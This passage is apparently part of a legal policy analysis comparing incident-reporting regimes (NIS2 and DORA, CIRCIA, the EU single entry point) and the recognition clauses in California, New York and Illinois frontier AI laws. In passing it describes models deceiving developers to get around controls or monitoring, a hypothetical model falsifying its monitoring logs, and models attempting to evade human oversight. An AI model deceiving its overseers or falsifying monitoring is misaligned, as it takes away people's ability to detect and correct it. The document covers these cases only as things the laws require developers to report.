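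The access condition applies only to notification. An authority doesn't need a copy of every hospital's backup policy, but a CSIRT that doesn't know about an attack can't help the victim or warn the next target. According to Recital 24 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the condition is meant to keep the handling of notifications consistent and effective. The recital allows the sector's authority to forward reports without undue delay, so the NIS2 authority doesn't necessarily need a login to the other authority's database to have "immediate" access.

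Guidelines from the European Commission (2023) set out how to judge whether a sector law is equivalent to NIS2. Its risk management rules should, for example, address the physical security of computer systems as well as hacking, including system failures, human error and natural disasters. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes guidance on NIS2 interplay with sector specific laws*, the guidelines also cover each stage of NIS2 reporting. A sector law would need to require an early warning within 24 hours, later updates and a final report on the root cause. NIS2 also requires organizations to notify the people who use their services, so a law that required only reports to government could fall short.

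The Commission found only one law equivalent to NIS2, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets cybersecurity rules for financial firms. This was expected, because the preamble to NIS2 already named DORA as the law that financial firms should follow. The EU's test would allow recognition of incident reporting alone, but DORA met it for both risk management and reporting, and replaces NIS2 on both.

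### What changes for a bank

Suppose attackers shut down a bank's payment system. Without Article 4, the bank would report to its financial supervisor under DORA and to a NIS2 authority or CSIRT as well. With Article 4, it reports under DORA alone, on these deadlines:

| Stage | NIS2 | DORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First notice | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
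| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the fuller report |

DORA's deadlines differ slightly from those in NIS2. A bank that classifies the attack quickly has to send its first notice sooner under DORA. But a bank that sends its first notice at the 24-hour limit can submit its fuller report up to 96 hours after becoming aware of the attack, a day later than NIS2 would allow. EU regulators had not yet settled DORA's exact deadlines when the Commission published its guidelines. The Commission judged the structure of the reporting system, and DORA required the regulators to keep their deadlines consistent with NIS2 and to justify any departure.

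DORA requires the financial supervisor to pass details of major incidents to the NIS2 authorities "in a timely manner", so a bank files only once. Member states can also require banks to send their reports directly to the CSIRT, which gets the information to the CSIRT sooner but brings back some of the duplicate work.

Article 4 of NIS2 exempts the bank from the directive's supervision and enforcement provisions as well as its duties, so if the bank reports late, the financial supervisor deals with it under DORA. For Canadian prospectuses, by contrast, the SEC accepted Canada's rules on content but kept its own enforcement powers. The EU can more easily give up enforcement under NIS2 because the financial supervisor also applies EU law.

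DORA's definition of a reportable incident also replaces the NIS2 definition. An attack on a bank could be "significant" under NIS2 without being "major" under DORA. The bank would then have no duty to report it under either law, and the CSIRT might never learn of it, even with access to the reports that DORA requires.

The bank may still have to make other reports. If the attackers stole customers' personal data, for instance, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the bank to notify a data protection authority separately, normally within 72 hours, and Article 4 doesn't affect that duty.

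### The US exception for similar reports

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) creates a general duty to report attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The duty will take effect only when CISA's final rule does. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a firm will have 72 hours to report a covered incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. It must also send supplemental reports when it has new information.

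Congress knew that many of these firms already reported to other agencies, so it made an exception for a firm required by law, regulation or contract to give another federal agency "substantially similar" information within a "substantially similar" time. The exception is available only after CISA and the other agency have made an agreement and set up a way to share the reports, so a firm can't qualify just by sending CISA a copy of a report it filed elsewhere.

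In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA explained how it would judge similarity. It would ask whether the fields in the other agency's report were "functionally equivalent" to its own, so two forms could use different wording as long as they collected the same facts. The other agency's deadline would also have to be early enough for that agency to share the report with CISA by CISA's deadline. CISA would publish its agreements, and each firm would be responsible for checking that an agreement covered its situation.

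This test is much narrower than the ones for Canadian prospectuses and EU insurance equivalence. The SEC judged whether the Canadian disclosure system as a whole protected investors, while CISA would compare individual fields and deadlines. A narrow test suits a single report because CISA needs only certain facts within a certain time, and doesn't have to decide whether another agency is a good regulator in general.

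### One ransomware attack and two reports

Suppose CIRCIA's rule is in force, and a company that makes parts for military aircraft finds its files encrypted at 9 a.m. on a Monday, along with a ransom demand. The company already has to report such attacks to the Department of War within 72 hours, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains, and CIRCIA's rule also requires a report within 72 hours. The company discovers the attack and forms a reasonable belief about it at the same moment, so both reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

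The company reports to the department at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, 54 hours after it found the attack. Under CIRCIA, a federal agency that receives an incident report must normally pass it to CISA within 24 hours, unless an agreement sets a shorter period. If the department took the full 24 hours, the report would reach CISA at 3 p.m. on Thursday, six hours after CISA's deadline.

An agreement that required forwarding within two hours would solve the problem in this case, but two hours would be too slow if the company waited until 8 a.m. on Thursday to report. Although both agencies have a 72-hour limit, the department's deadline would probably fail the test under the 2024 proposal unless its system forwarded reports almost instantly, because identical deadlines leave no time for forwarding.

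The content raises a different problem. The forms below are invented and much simpler than real ones:

| Information | On the department's form? | On CISA's form? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company name and contact details | Yes | Yes | The department forwards it |
| Systems affected and dates | Yes | Yes | The department forwards it |
| How the attackers got in | Yes | Yes | The department forwards it |
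| Military contracts affected | Yes | No | CISA doesn't need it |
| Security measures in place before the attack | No | Yes | CISA is missing a field |
| Ransom payment | No | Yes | The company reports it to CISA separately |

The agencies could add the missing field to the department's form. They could also ask the company to send CISA that one answer separately, but the company would then have to deal with both agencies during the attack, which the exception is supposed to prevent. Or CISA could decide that the field doesn't matter enough to block recognition, though if it did this often, it would be hard to call the two forms functionally equivalent.

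Suppose the company pays the ransom on Friday at noon. Under CIRCIA, it has until noon on Saturday to report the payment to CISA. The department's rule has no similar deadline for ransom payments, so an agreement that covers only the incident report would not remove this duty. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would also have to preserve records of the attack for at least two years, even if the exception had spared it from filing the incident report with CISA.

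The result also depends on what the attackers hit. The department's reporting duty covers, among other things, defence information and the systems that hold it. If the attack had shut down only a separate factory that makes civilian parts, the company might have had nothing to report to the department. It would then have to report to CISA directly, because the exception applies only to firms that owe another agency a similar report.

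A publicly listed company may also have to tell investors about an incident. The SEC requires disclosure within four business days after the company determines that the incident is material. This period starts at a different point from CISA's 72 hours and can end well after them. The disclosure is also public, so a company would be unwise to include the technical details that CISA wants while the attack is still going on. The SEC's rule is therefore a poor candidate for recognition, although it may concern the same attack.

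### The report must reach the authority that gave up its own

Under both the EU and US arrangements, an authority gives up its own report only if the report made under the other law will reach it. NIS2 requires the sector law to provide for this, while CIRCIA requires an agreement between agencies.

An authority can ask for a firm's records when it needs them, but it has to know about an attack before it can ask about it. New York's frontier AI law has a similar safeguard, because it requires developers to give the state a copy of any report they make under a recognized federal rule.

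The firm can send the same report to both authorities, or the first authority can forward it to the second. Sending it to both takes the firm little extra work if they accept the same form, and the second authority doesn't have to wait for the first. The case for forwarding is stronger during an attack, when each extra contact takes time away from the firm's response.

The choice also affects who is to blame when a report goes missing. If a firm forgets to send a copy, it has broken its duty. But if a bank reports correctly under DORA and its supervisor fails to forward the report, the NIS2 authority does not get the information and has no offence by the bank to punish. Similarly, in the US example, it would make little sense to penalize the company for a delay inside the Department of War. An agreement between authorities therefore needs its own deadline for forwarding and some way to notice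 when reports stop arriving.

### How much duplication there is

A 2023 Department of Homeland Security report on harmonizing incident reporting counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements in effect, administered by 22 agencies, and 52 when it included proposed ones. The rules differed on what counts as an incident, when a firm must report it and what the report must contain. The department recommended common definitions, timelines and forms, and suggested looking at a single reporting portal. It also asked Congress to remove legal barriers to harmonization, which suggests that some agencies couldn't align their rules by agreement alone.

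No single firm faces all 45 rules. A bank and a pipeline company answer to different agencies, so many of the rules never overlap. These figures also don't show how many firms report the same attack twice, or how long the second report takes.

Estimates for CIRCIA come closer to measuring the overlap. CISA expected its proposed rule to cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Poireault (2026) writes in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that 72,000 defence contractors already report to the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) and would also have to report to CISA. If CISA's estimate includes all of these contractors, they are more than a fifth of the entities covered. An agreement with the Defense Department could therefore remove a good deal of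 duplication. However, most firms have no reportable attack in a given year, so there would be far fewer duplicate reports than contractors.

*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, lists businesses' main complaints about the 2024 proposal. They thought the rule covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, that it collected too much sensitive information from victims, and that it took no substantial steps to harmonize CIRCIA with other reporting rules. The last complaint is partly justified, because a firm gets no benefit from the statute's seemingly generous exception until two agencies have compared their forms, connected their systems and signed an agreement. With 22 agencies administering reporting rules, that could take years.

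CISA has a reasonable reply on content, though not on speed. It wants technical details that help it spot a campaign across many victims, while a financial regulator may care more about whether customers can reach their money. If CISA accepted every roughly similar report, it could end up with thousands that it couldn't compare. In November 2026 it updated its existing, mostly voluntary reporting form, partly to make reports easier to compare. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the new form uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods so that CISA can connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated.

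CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It then planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that the agency held the meetings in June. CISA missed another target in September and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

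Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said shortly before this that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The review was still under way on 11 November, and the final provisions and effective date are unknown, according to MeriTalk. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. CISA could still change the 2024 similarity test, but not the requirement for an agreement between agencies, which is in the statute.

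### The EU's proposed single entry point

The EU has been considering a single entry point for incident reports as a different way to reduce duplicate work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* sums up the idea as "report once, share many". A firm would submit information about an incident once, and the portal would send it to each authority entitled to receive it.

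Every reporting duty would stay in force under the proposal, so this isn't recognition. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal changes how organizations submit NIS2 reports but not the deadline, the required information or the authorities that must receive them. The bank whose customers lost personal data would use one website instead of two, but the financial supervisor and the data protection authority would each still get a report.

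A portal avoids the hardest part of recognition, since nobody has to decide whether two laws are equivalent and no authority gives up its report. But it saves less work when the laws require different information. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called the portal a positive step and also asked for a single reporting template. It complained that mismatched timelines force companies to file premature updates, and asked for the portal to cover six laws, including the AI Act. The European Commission seems to have accepted at least part of this argument, since it pointed to DORA's standard templates as a model for reports under other laws.

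In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to putting the portal at EU level. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argued that victims trust their national CSIRTs, which help them respond to an attack as well as take the report. The governments also argued that an EU portal would bring little benefit to most organizations, which operate in only one or a few member states, and would complicate their reporting. They worried that a single database of incidents from 27 countries would be a valuable target for attackers, and that if it failed, reporting could fail across the EU.

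The security objection is serious, though how serious depends on the portal's design. A portal that forwards reports and deletes them is a less attractive target than one that stores them, although both could go offline. Cost seems a weaker objection. The Council of the EU's *Single-entry point for incident reporting* (2026), a summary of a technical workshop, reports an estimate of €6 million, plus €500,000 for each additional law. That is small for a system covering the whole EU, even if it leaves out national authorities' spending to connect.

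The six governments proposed an EU website that would tell organizations where to report but would not collect reports itself. They also wanted to align deadlines, forms and definitions more closely, and said this should come first. That order makes sense, because a common form would help firms even without a portal, and if the forms still differed, a portal could put several long questionnaires on one page.

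The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, largely took their side in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), each member state would have a national entry point for reports under different EU laws, supported by an EU-level information point. The Council also wants clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. A bank that operates only in Spain could get most of the benefit of the Commission's plan this way, but a firm with reporting duties in five countries might still have to use five portals.

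The same position would reduce some reporting directly. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that organizations would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. None of this is law yet, and the Council can start negotiating with the European Parliament only after Parliament adopts its own position.

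## California and New York: recognition of federal incident reporting alone

The frontier AI laws of California and New York each let the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule while the duty to publish a frontier AI framework stays in force. Both laws therefore already allow frontier AI incident reporting to be recognized on its own. Neither state appears to have used this power by December 2026, and no federal rule was ready to be recognized.

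California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

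- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

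A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

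### California's clause, step by step

The recognition clause is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of California's Business and Professions Code. It works like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.
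2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intent to Cal OES.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions for designation.

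Cal OES need not designate anything, but it must revoke a designation once the conditions are no longer met. This makes it harder to delay withdrawal because of the disruption the SEC warned about, though Cal OES still has to notice that the federal standard has changed. Unlike the SEC's arrangement with Australia, the law sets no schedule for checking.

California also keeps the power to penalize violations. If a large developer elects a federal standard and then files its report late, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, whether or not the federal agency acts. Under NIS2, by contrast, a bank that reports late under DORA answers only to its financial supervisor. California's arrangement suits a state that doubts whether federal officials will enforce their own rule. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

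Because the clause covers guidance documents, it can make voluntary guidance binding. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within five days. The agency can't punish a developer that ignores it. But if California designates the guidance and a developer declares that it will follow it, a report on the sixth day violates California law, even though the state's own rule allows 15 days. The law sets no notice period for withdrawing a declaration, however, so the developer could apparently withdraw on the fourth day and return to the 15-day deadline.

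The 24-hour duty is in the same section, so a developer that elects a federal standard follows federal rules on emergencies too. This is riskier than recognizing the ordinary report, because if a model has helped someone plan an attack on a water plant in Fresno, local police need the warning more than a federal office does. Cal OES could reasonably insist that a federal standard have an equally fast emergency duty, since the standard must match the section's requirements. The law leaves open whether telling a federal office within 24 hours is equivalent to telling the authority best placed to respond.

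### Duties that remain in each state

Recognition leaves most of both laws in place:

| Residual duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Yes | Yes |
| Send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
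| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | Yes | No specific rules |
| Register and pay towards the cost of oversight | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |

Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, which can begin long before any release. The summaries go to the same state offices as incident reports. A large developer that chose a federal standard would therefore still file summaries with each state several times a year, which limits how much recognition can reduce paperwork.

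California's whistleblower rules partly offset what the state might lose by recognizing federal reports. If an employee who works on critical safety risks tells the state Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger, the developer can't retaliate. An employee could therefore still report an incident to California if the company hid it from the federal agency. New York's original law had similar protections, but the amended version dropped them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

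New York may add to its residual duties. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research carried out by AI. The bill would also let the state fine developers for each day of a violation.

### New York's shorter deadline and its copy of the report

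Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought New York's definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident into line with California's, and the recognition clause follows nearly the same steps. The main differences are in the deadline and in what the state receives:

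| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Test for a federal standard | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Copy of the federal report | Not required | Required at the same time |
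| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The recognition clause works in only one direction, although Cooley calls it "federal reciprocity", since nothing requires a federal agency to accept a report made to New York.

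The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send its incident reports to DIGIT "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". New York can therefore recognize a federal rule that makes no provision for the states and still see every report. Unlike CISA under CIRCIA, it doesn't need an agreement with the federal agency. If a report never reaches DIGIT, the developer is at fault and the state can penalize it.

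New York also defined the scope of recognition more carefully. California's recognition covers its whole incident-reporting section, which works because the duty to send internal-use summaries is in a different section. New York put both duties in one section, so its clause waives only subdivision three, which covers incident reports. If New York had copied California's wording, a developer might have argued that electing a federal incident rule also excused it from the quarterly summaries.

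New York can still limit the benefit of recognition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, while California's agency has no such power under its law. The RAISE Act specifically allows DIGIT to consider requiring more information after an incident. Such a requirement would probably fall outside subdivision three, so a developer could fully meet the federal standard and still have to send New York a follow-up report. EU member states used their "general good" powers in a similar way in the 1990s.

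### What California would not see

California has no rule requiring developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports, which matters most for its annual incident summary. Each year, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks required reports, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send it and may review reports from the public, but it can't review a report that went only to a federal agency.

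Suppose developers have five critical safety incidents in 2028 and report two to Cal OES and three to a federal agency under a designated standard. Unless California learns about those three another way, its next summary will cover only two incidents. A legislator could then conclude that incidents were becoming rarer when developers had only changed where they reported them. The problem would be worst if every developer elected the federal standard, because an empty summary would make it look as if no incidents had occurred.

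The first summary won't have this gap, since California has made no designations. Later summaries will depend largely on whether the federal agency chooses to share its reports with California, because the state law, unlike NIS2 and CIRCIA, doesn't make sharing a condition of recognition.

One defence of California's approach is that a federal agency is better placed to deal with most of these incidents, since a stolen model or a weapons plot is a national security matter. Another is that each extra copy of a report could leak, but this argument is weak because California already trusts Cal OES with the same reports from developers that haven't elected a federal standard. California also keeps the internal-use summaries and the whistleblower channel. But a summary every three months is a poor substitute for an incident report, and New York's solution places very little burden on developers.

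California could add a copy rule by amending its law. It is less clear whether Cal OES could add one itself, since the law only lets it designate federal standards and doesn't mention attaching conditions to them. New York's DIGIT might also help, since it can pass incident reports to other governmental entities at its discretion and so could forward the copies it receives to California. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could securely share frontier AI safety reports in general through an existing platform for financial regulators.

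### A federal rule with a seven-day deadline

Suppose a federal agency requires developers to report a critical safety incident within seven days of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The rule uses the states' definition of an incident, requires the same facts and imposes the same duty to report emergencies within 24 hours.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. They conclude at once that this is a critical safety incident, though nobody is in immediate danger. Without recognition, the developer owes three reports:

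| Report to | Time allowed | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Federal agency | 7 days | Monday 8 March |
| California | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The federal rule should pass California's test, because its deadline is stricter and everything else is the same. If Cal OES designates the rule and the developer elects to follow it, the developer reports to the federal agency by 8 March and sends California nothing. If the developer files on 10 March, it has broken California law, although the state's own rule would have given it until 16 March.

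New York's test is harder to pass. The federal deadline of seven days is longer than New York's 72 hours, so the federal rule isn't stricter. It would also be hard to call a deadline more than twice as long "substantially equivalent", and the law's history makes it even harder. When New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, it kept its 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days, which suggests that the legislature cared about speed. If DIGIT refuses to designate the federal rule, the developer still has to report to New York by Thursday.

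So the same federal rule could qualify for recognition in one state but not the other, even though both define an incident the same way. A federal agency that wanted both states to recognize its rule would have to set a deadline close to 72 hours.

The developer could also avoid the problem by sending all three agencies the same report by Thursday morning. Both states ask for the same four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Recognition would save the developer little writing. It might save more work afterwards if the developer had to answer questions from one agency instead of three, but neither state promises to stop asking questions.

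### What "substantially equivalent" leaves undecided

Neither law defines "substantially equivalent" or specifies whether a stricter requirement in one area can make up for a weaker one in another. The seven-day example was fairly easy to judge because only the deadline differed. A real federal rule would probably be stricter than the states' rules in some ways and weaker in others. For example, it might cover more kinds of incident but allow more time to report them.

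The words "to the extent that" are also ambiguous. Suppose Cal OES designates a federal rule that covers deaths and injuries but not a model that deceives its developer. On one reading, a developer that fully follows the federal rule has no further reporting duty, so it doesn't have to report the deception to anyone. On another, the developer is compliant only for the incidents the federal rule covers and must still report the rest under California law. The second reading makes more sense in a safety law, but the developer would then have to follow two reporting rules, which recognition was supposed to avoid. Cal OES could prevent most such cases by refusing to designate a rule with a narrower definition of an incident than California's.

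It's also unclear whether a state should consider how the federal agency applies its rule in practice. Both laws base the comparison on the standards or requirements in the federal document, which suggests that only the text matters. An excellent federal rule could then qualify even if the agency had too few staff to read the reports. By contrast, the SEC's arrangement with Australia required the SEC to also consider how Australia put its rules into effect.

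CISA's field-by-field comparison would resolve some of these questions for cyber incidents, and DIGIT could adopt a similar method under its general rulemaking power. Cal OES would probably have to explain its method when it designates a federal standard, so developers in California might not learn what the test means until the state applies it.

### The status of designations

There is no public sign that either state has designated a federal standard or proposed one for designation. In August 2026, Cal OES's web page on California's law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directed developers to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries and listed no federal alternative. New York's power to designate takes effect only on 1 January 2027, with the rest of its law.

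New York also appointed a deputy director for the RAISE Act in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened a registration portal and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. These steps suggest that New York expects developers to report to it directly, at least at first.

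### H.R. 9477 as a candidate

The most promising candidate is the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which deals only with incident reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran thought a separate bill might attract more bipartisan support than a broader one. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) showed the bill in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with no amendments. The states couldn't designate it unless Congress passed it.

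The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary could set a shorter deadline and would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't specify a deadline for these urgent reports, so a state would need to see the Secretary's rules before comparing them with its own 24-hour duty. The Secretary would also decide which developers and models the bill covers.

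The bill's list of reportable events is broader than the states' lists in most respects. It includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal model weights, and dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, even if no one has been hurt. It also covers near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm.

But the bill may not cover every incident that the state laws do. Suppose a criminal sets a model to run an investment fraud without supervision, and the model steals more than $1 billion. This could be a critical safety incident under both state laws, which include theft by deception. The bill does not list fraud, so the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also evaded control or the Secretary had added fraud by regulation.

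The bill's restrictions on the use of reports are a bigger problem for the states. No one could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer in court, and no state could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes an exception for enforcing its own requirements, but a state that sued over a late federal report would be enforcing state law. California and New York both treat failure to meet the federal standard as a state violation, and the bill could make that violation very hard to prove. New York would get its copy of each report but might not be able to use it against the developer.

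The bill also protects reports from disclosure under state law. This protection is presumably aimed at public-records requests, but a developer might argue that it overrides New York's copy rule. California also might not get the reports from the federal government, because the sharing provision defines "agency" by reference to a federal statute and appears to cover only federal agencies.

The bill's seven-day deadline should satisfy California's requirements but would probably not satisfy New York's unless the Secretary shortened it. Both states would still have to decide whether the restrictions on using reports, and any gaps in coverage, made the bill less than equivalent to their own laws. The bill has no general preemption clause, so developers would have state reporting duties alongside the federal one unless the states chose to recognize it.

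### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is a weaker candidate. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs several departments and security agencies to take a more active role in AI risks while continuing to favour voluntary cooperation with companies. Instructions to agencies don't give developers a reporting standard to meet. However, an agency could publish reporting guidance under the order, and the states could designate that guidance even if it were voluntary.

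The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies, seems even less suitable. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those subjects are closer to a frontier AI framework than to incident reporting. An agreement between the president and some companies also probably does not count as a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

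Another bill, H.R. 9333, could create a voluntary reporting programme. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical standards, to collect reports of AI flaws. Guidance from that programme could be the type of document a state can recognize. But it would cover flaws of all kinds, so a state would have to decide whether its purpose included catastrophic risk.

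### Reports to other states and foreign governments

Both clauses apply only to federal documents. California can't designate New York's reporting rule, even though New York defines an incident the same way and has a much shorter deadline. A developer with an incident in 2027 will therefore have to report to both states and to Illinois. Illinois's own recognition clause also requires a federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits.

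Foreign law is excluded too, so neither state can accept a serious incident report made under the EU AI Act in place of the report its own law requires. A report prepared for the EU could satisfy a state only indirectly, if a federal rule let developers comply by sending that report to the federal agency and the state designated that rule. Otherwise, the state legislatures would have to amend their laws to recognize foreign reports.

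## Illinois and Congress: package recognition and preemption by category

Like California and New York, Illinois recognizes only federal rules, but its standard is stricter. To be recognized, a federal rule must match Illinois law on all three of incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits. Congress has considered a bill that would preempt state law on incident reporting, audits and transparency.

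Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds. Its main addition is an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither other state requires one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

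Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

### Three conditions at once

The recognition clause is section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It directs the emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet three main conditions:

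- The incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter.
- The federal document aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act".
- Large developers must undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and their incident reporting, under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

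As in the other two states, the federal document doesn't have to require any report to the state, and a developer that elects the federal rule and then breaks it violates state law.

Suppose Congress copied Illinois's incident-reporting duty into federal law word for word and enacted nothing else. California and New York could designate the federal rule. Illinois could not, even though the rule would be identical to its own, because it wouldn't require audits. The table assumes that whatever the federal rule covers is at least as strict as state law:

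| What the federal rule covers | California and New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting alone | Can designate | Can't designate |
| Incident reporting and risk mitigation, without audits | Can designate | Can't designate |
| Incident reporting and risk mitigation, with audits of both | Can designate | Must designate |
| Risk mitigation and audits, without incident reporting | Can't designate | Can't designate |

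The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill that deals only with incident reports, would therefore fail in Illinois whatever deadline it set.

The extra burden on developers would be small, because Illinois requires mostly the same brief facts as the other two states and a developer could reuse its federal report. Illinois would also still receive a report of every incident. If it designated a federal rule, it might not receive them all, because it has no equivalent of New York's requirement that developers send the state a copy.

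### How much of the Act recognition would waive

Section 17 of the Illinois Act treats a developer as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal rule. The California and New York clauses refer only to incident reporting. The Illinois Act also covers frameworks, transparency reports, audits, registration and whistleblowers, and section 17 leaves open how many of these duties a developer could drop.

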